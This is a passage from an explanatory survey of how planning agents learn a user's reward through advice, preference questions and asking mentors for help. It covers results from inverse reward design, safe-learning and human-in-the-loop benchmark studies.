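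A user can also volunteer information. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compares two kinds of advice. In *action advice*, the user names the best action in a state. In *successor advice*, the user also names the outcome that makes the action worthwhile. For example, if a driver tells a navigation device to take road Y, the device could obey and then switch back to the shorter road X as soon as possible. If the driver adds that the goal is to see the canyon, the device can infer that the view is valuable and stay on Y until the canyon.

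In 50 random problems with 20 to 50 states, advice lowered regret under the user's true reward function much faster than bound questions did, but bound questions were much better at lowering the largest regret over the reward set. A planner that relies on advice may therefore have a good policy long before the stopping test can confirm it.

The best way to give advice depended on the problem. In the random problems, when the user gave all the advice at once, successor advice was much more useful than action advice. Giving one piece at a time and replanning after each also beat giving all the action advice at once, with fewer than ten pieces compared to an average of 17. In grid worlds, successor advice was barely more useful than action advice, because the action already made the intended next state obvious. In a third type of problem, with many equally short routes through states of unknown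 value, successor advice given all at once worked best. Giving one piece at a time did badly there because it rarely produced questions about anything off the current route.

### Active inverse reward design

*Active Inverse Reward Design* breaks the design of a proxy reward into a series of small choices. Each question offers a few reward functions, and the designer picks the one that produces the best behaviour in the training environment. The planner then updates its posterior as in inverse reward design.

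The paper's example is a flight-booking assistant for a user named Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The best flight in training is a nonstop one for $7. Her proxy reward selects it without accounting for overnight flights, so ordinary inverse reward design learns nothing about her preference on them. A question can instead offer her two reward functions that both ignore stops, one of which selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse for Alice than the nonstop one, but when she chooses the second reward function, the planner learns that she dislikes overnight flights.

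The planner picks the question with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − the average over r of H(answer | r),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The second term removes uncertainty that comes only from the designer's random errors. In the grass example with β = 1, a choice between the road proxy and the grass proxy has an uncertainty of 1 bit. About 0.53 bits of this are noise, so the expected gain is 0.47 bits. If both proxies led to the same behaviour, the answer would be pure noise and the gain would be 0.

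Unlike the current-solution rule, information gain doesn't depend on whether the answer could change the policy, so learning the horn's reward would count as progress even though the robot will never sound the horn.

In tests with simulated answers, asking as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour in new environments than full inverse reward design. Choosing questions for information gain improved the results substantially. Large questions were better at first, because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training, but small ones eventually achieved much lower regret.

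The designer can also set one or two weights while the others stay fixed. The planner could learn a reward with interactions between features from such questions, even though the questions were about linear reward functions. When it wrongly assumed the true reward was linear, it became almost certain of its answer but still had high regret.

Liampas extends the method to batches of environments. The planner asks the same question in every environment of a batch, and the designer answers separately for each. The original method came close to the best policy after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward function. The batch version identified it after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches. When new features appeared in each batch, it needed about 40 answers.

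Counting questions underestimates the work of answering them, since one question about ten environments requires ten answers. Liampas also tried asking for one overall answer per batch, but the posterior then did not converge on a reward function.

### Wrong answers

A single wrong answer to a bound question can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose w is 0.5 but the user says it is at least 1.5. The planner removes the true reward function from R, calculates a largest regret of 0 and stops asking. The robot then drives at once, with an actual regret of 0.5.

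The planner can allow a margin for error by taking "yes" to mean only that w is at least 0.5. The guarantee then holds even in this case, but a correct answer lowers the largest regret only to 0.4 instead of 0. When a user is unsure, Regan and Boutilier similarly assume that the reward is close to b, but they leave wrong answers to future work.

With a posterior, a wrong answer is easier to undo, because each answer changes the probabilities without ruling anything out. In the grass example, one wrong choice gives the wrong cost a probability of 0.88, and one right choice brings it back to 1/2. But this depends on a realistic β, the designer's assumed accuracy. If β is too high, the planner becomes overconfident, and if it is too low, the planner learns too little from each answer. The simulated designers in *Active Inverse Reward Design* were exactly as accurate as the planner assumed, so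 the paper's tests don't show what happens when β is wrong.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Questions before deployment can't cover a situation nobody anticipated, but an agent can ask for help when it meets one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest this approach for cases where no distinguishing levels are available for training.

Suppose the robot at the strange patch of ground can ask an expert whether r1 or r2 is correct, but asking subtracts c from its return. After asking, it takes the shortcut under r1, for a return of 10 − c, and stays under r2, for a return of −c, so asking has a regret of c in both cases. A minimax-regret robot that cannot randomize asks whenever c is below 2, the largest regret of the detour. If r1 has probability 0.9, a robot that maximizes expected return asks only if c is below 1. A maximin robot never asks, because staying guarantees 0 and asking guarantees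 only −c. This is the same problem as in Savage's objection about the ladder, except that asking also lowers the return.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help, even when some mistakes are permanent. Before taking an action, the agent checks whether the mentor has demonstrated it in a similar enough state. If not, it asks, and the mentor shows what to do. It also asks occasionally in familiar states. Both the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent asks less often over time.

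The agent never observes a reward, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the reward function. The bound therefore holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. It limits the largest shortfall over that set, though the shortfall is measured against the mentor instead of the best policy.

The guarantee requires a reliable measure of how similar two states are, and finding one remains an open problem. The guarantee also weakens quickly as states become more complex. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on questions over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and more than 500,000 when n = 10.

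An agent that asks for help when it is unsure can still ask at the wrong time. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the far right in training but can be anywhere in the test. The agent asked an expert for its next move whenever it was unsure which action to take. This helped, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as using an anomaly detector. The agent's internal representation did not seem to include the coin, which would explain why its uncertainty was a poor signal of when to ask.

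Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found a similar pattern more widely. They penalized each step under an expert's control and compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and requesting the expert at random, with a well-chosen frequency, often worked as well as more sophisticated methods.

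Language models have had trouble with this too. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Models could ask a simulated person for the details, but many gaps became apparent only during the work. With full information, four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39%. GPT-5.3-Codex discovered 14% of the missing details, and Claude Opus 4.6 discovered 61%.

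The benchmark also penalizes irrelevant questions. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of missing details the model discovers and the share of its questions that are relevant. A model that discovers four of five details but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. The same researchers trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of details it discovered. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.
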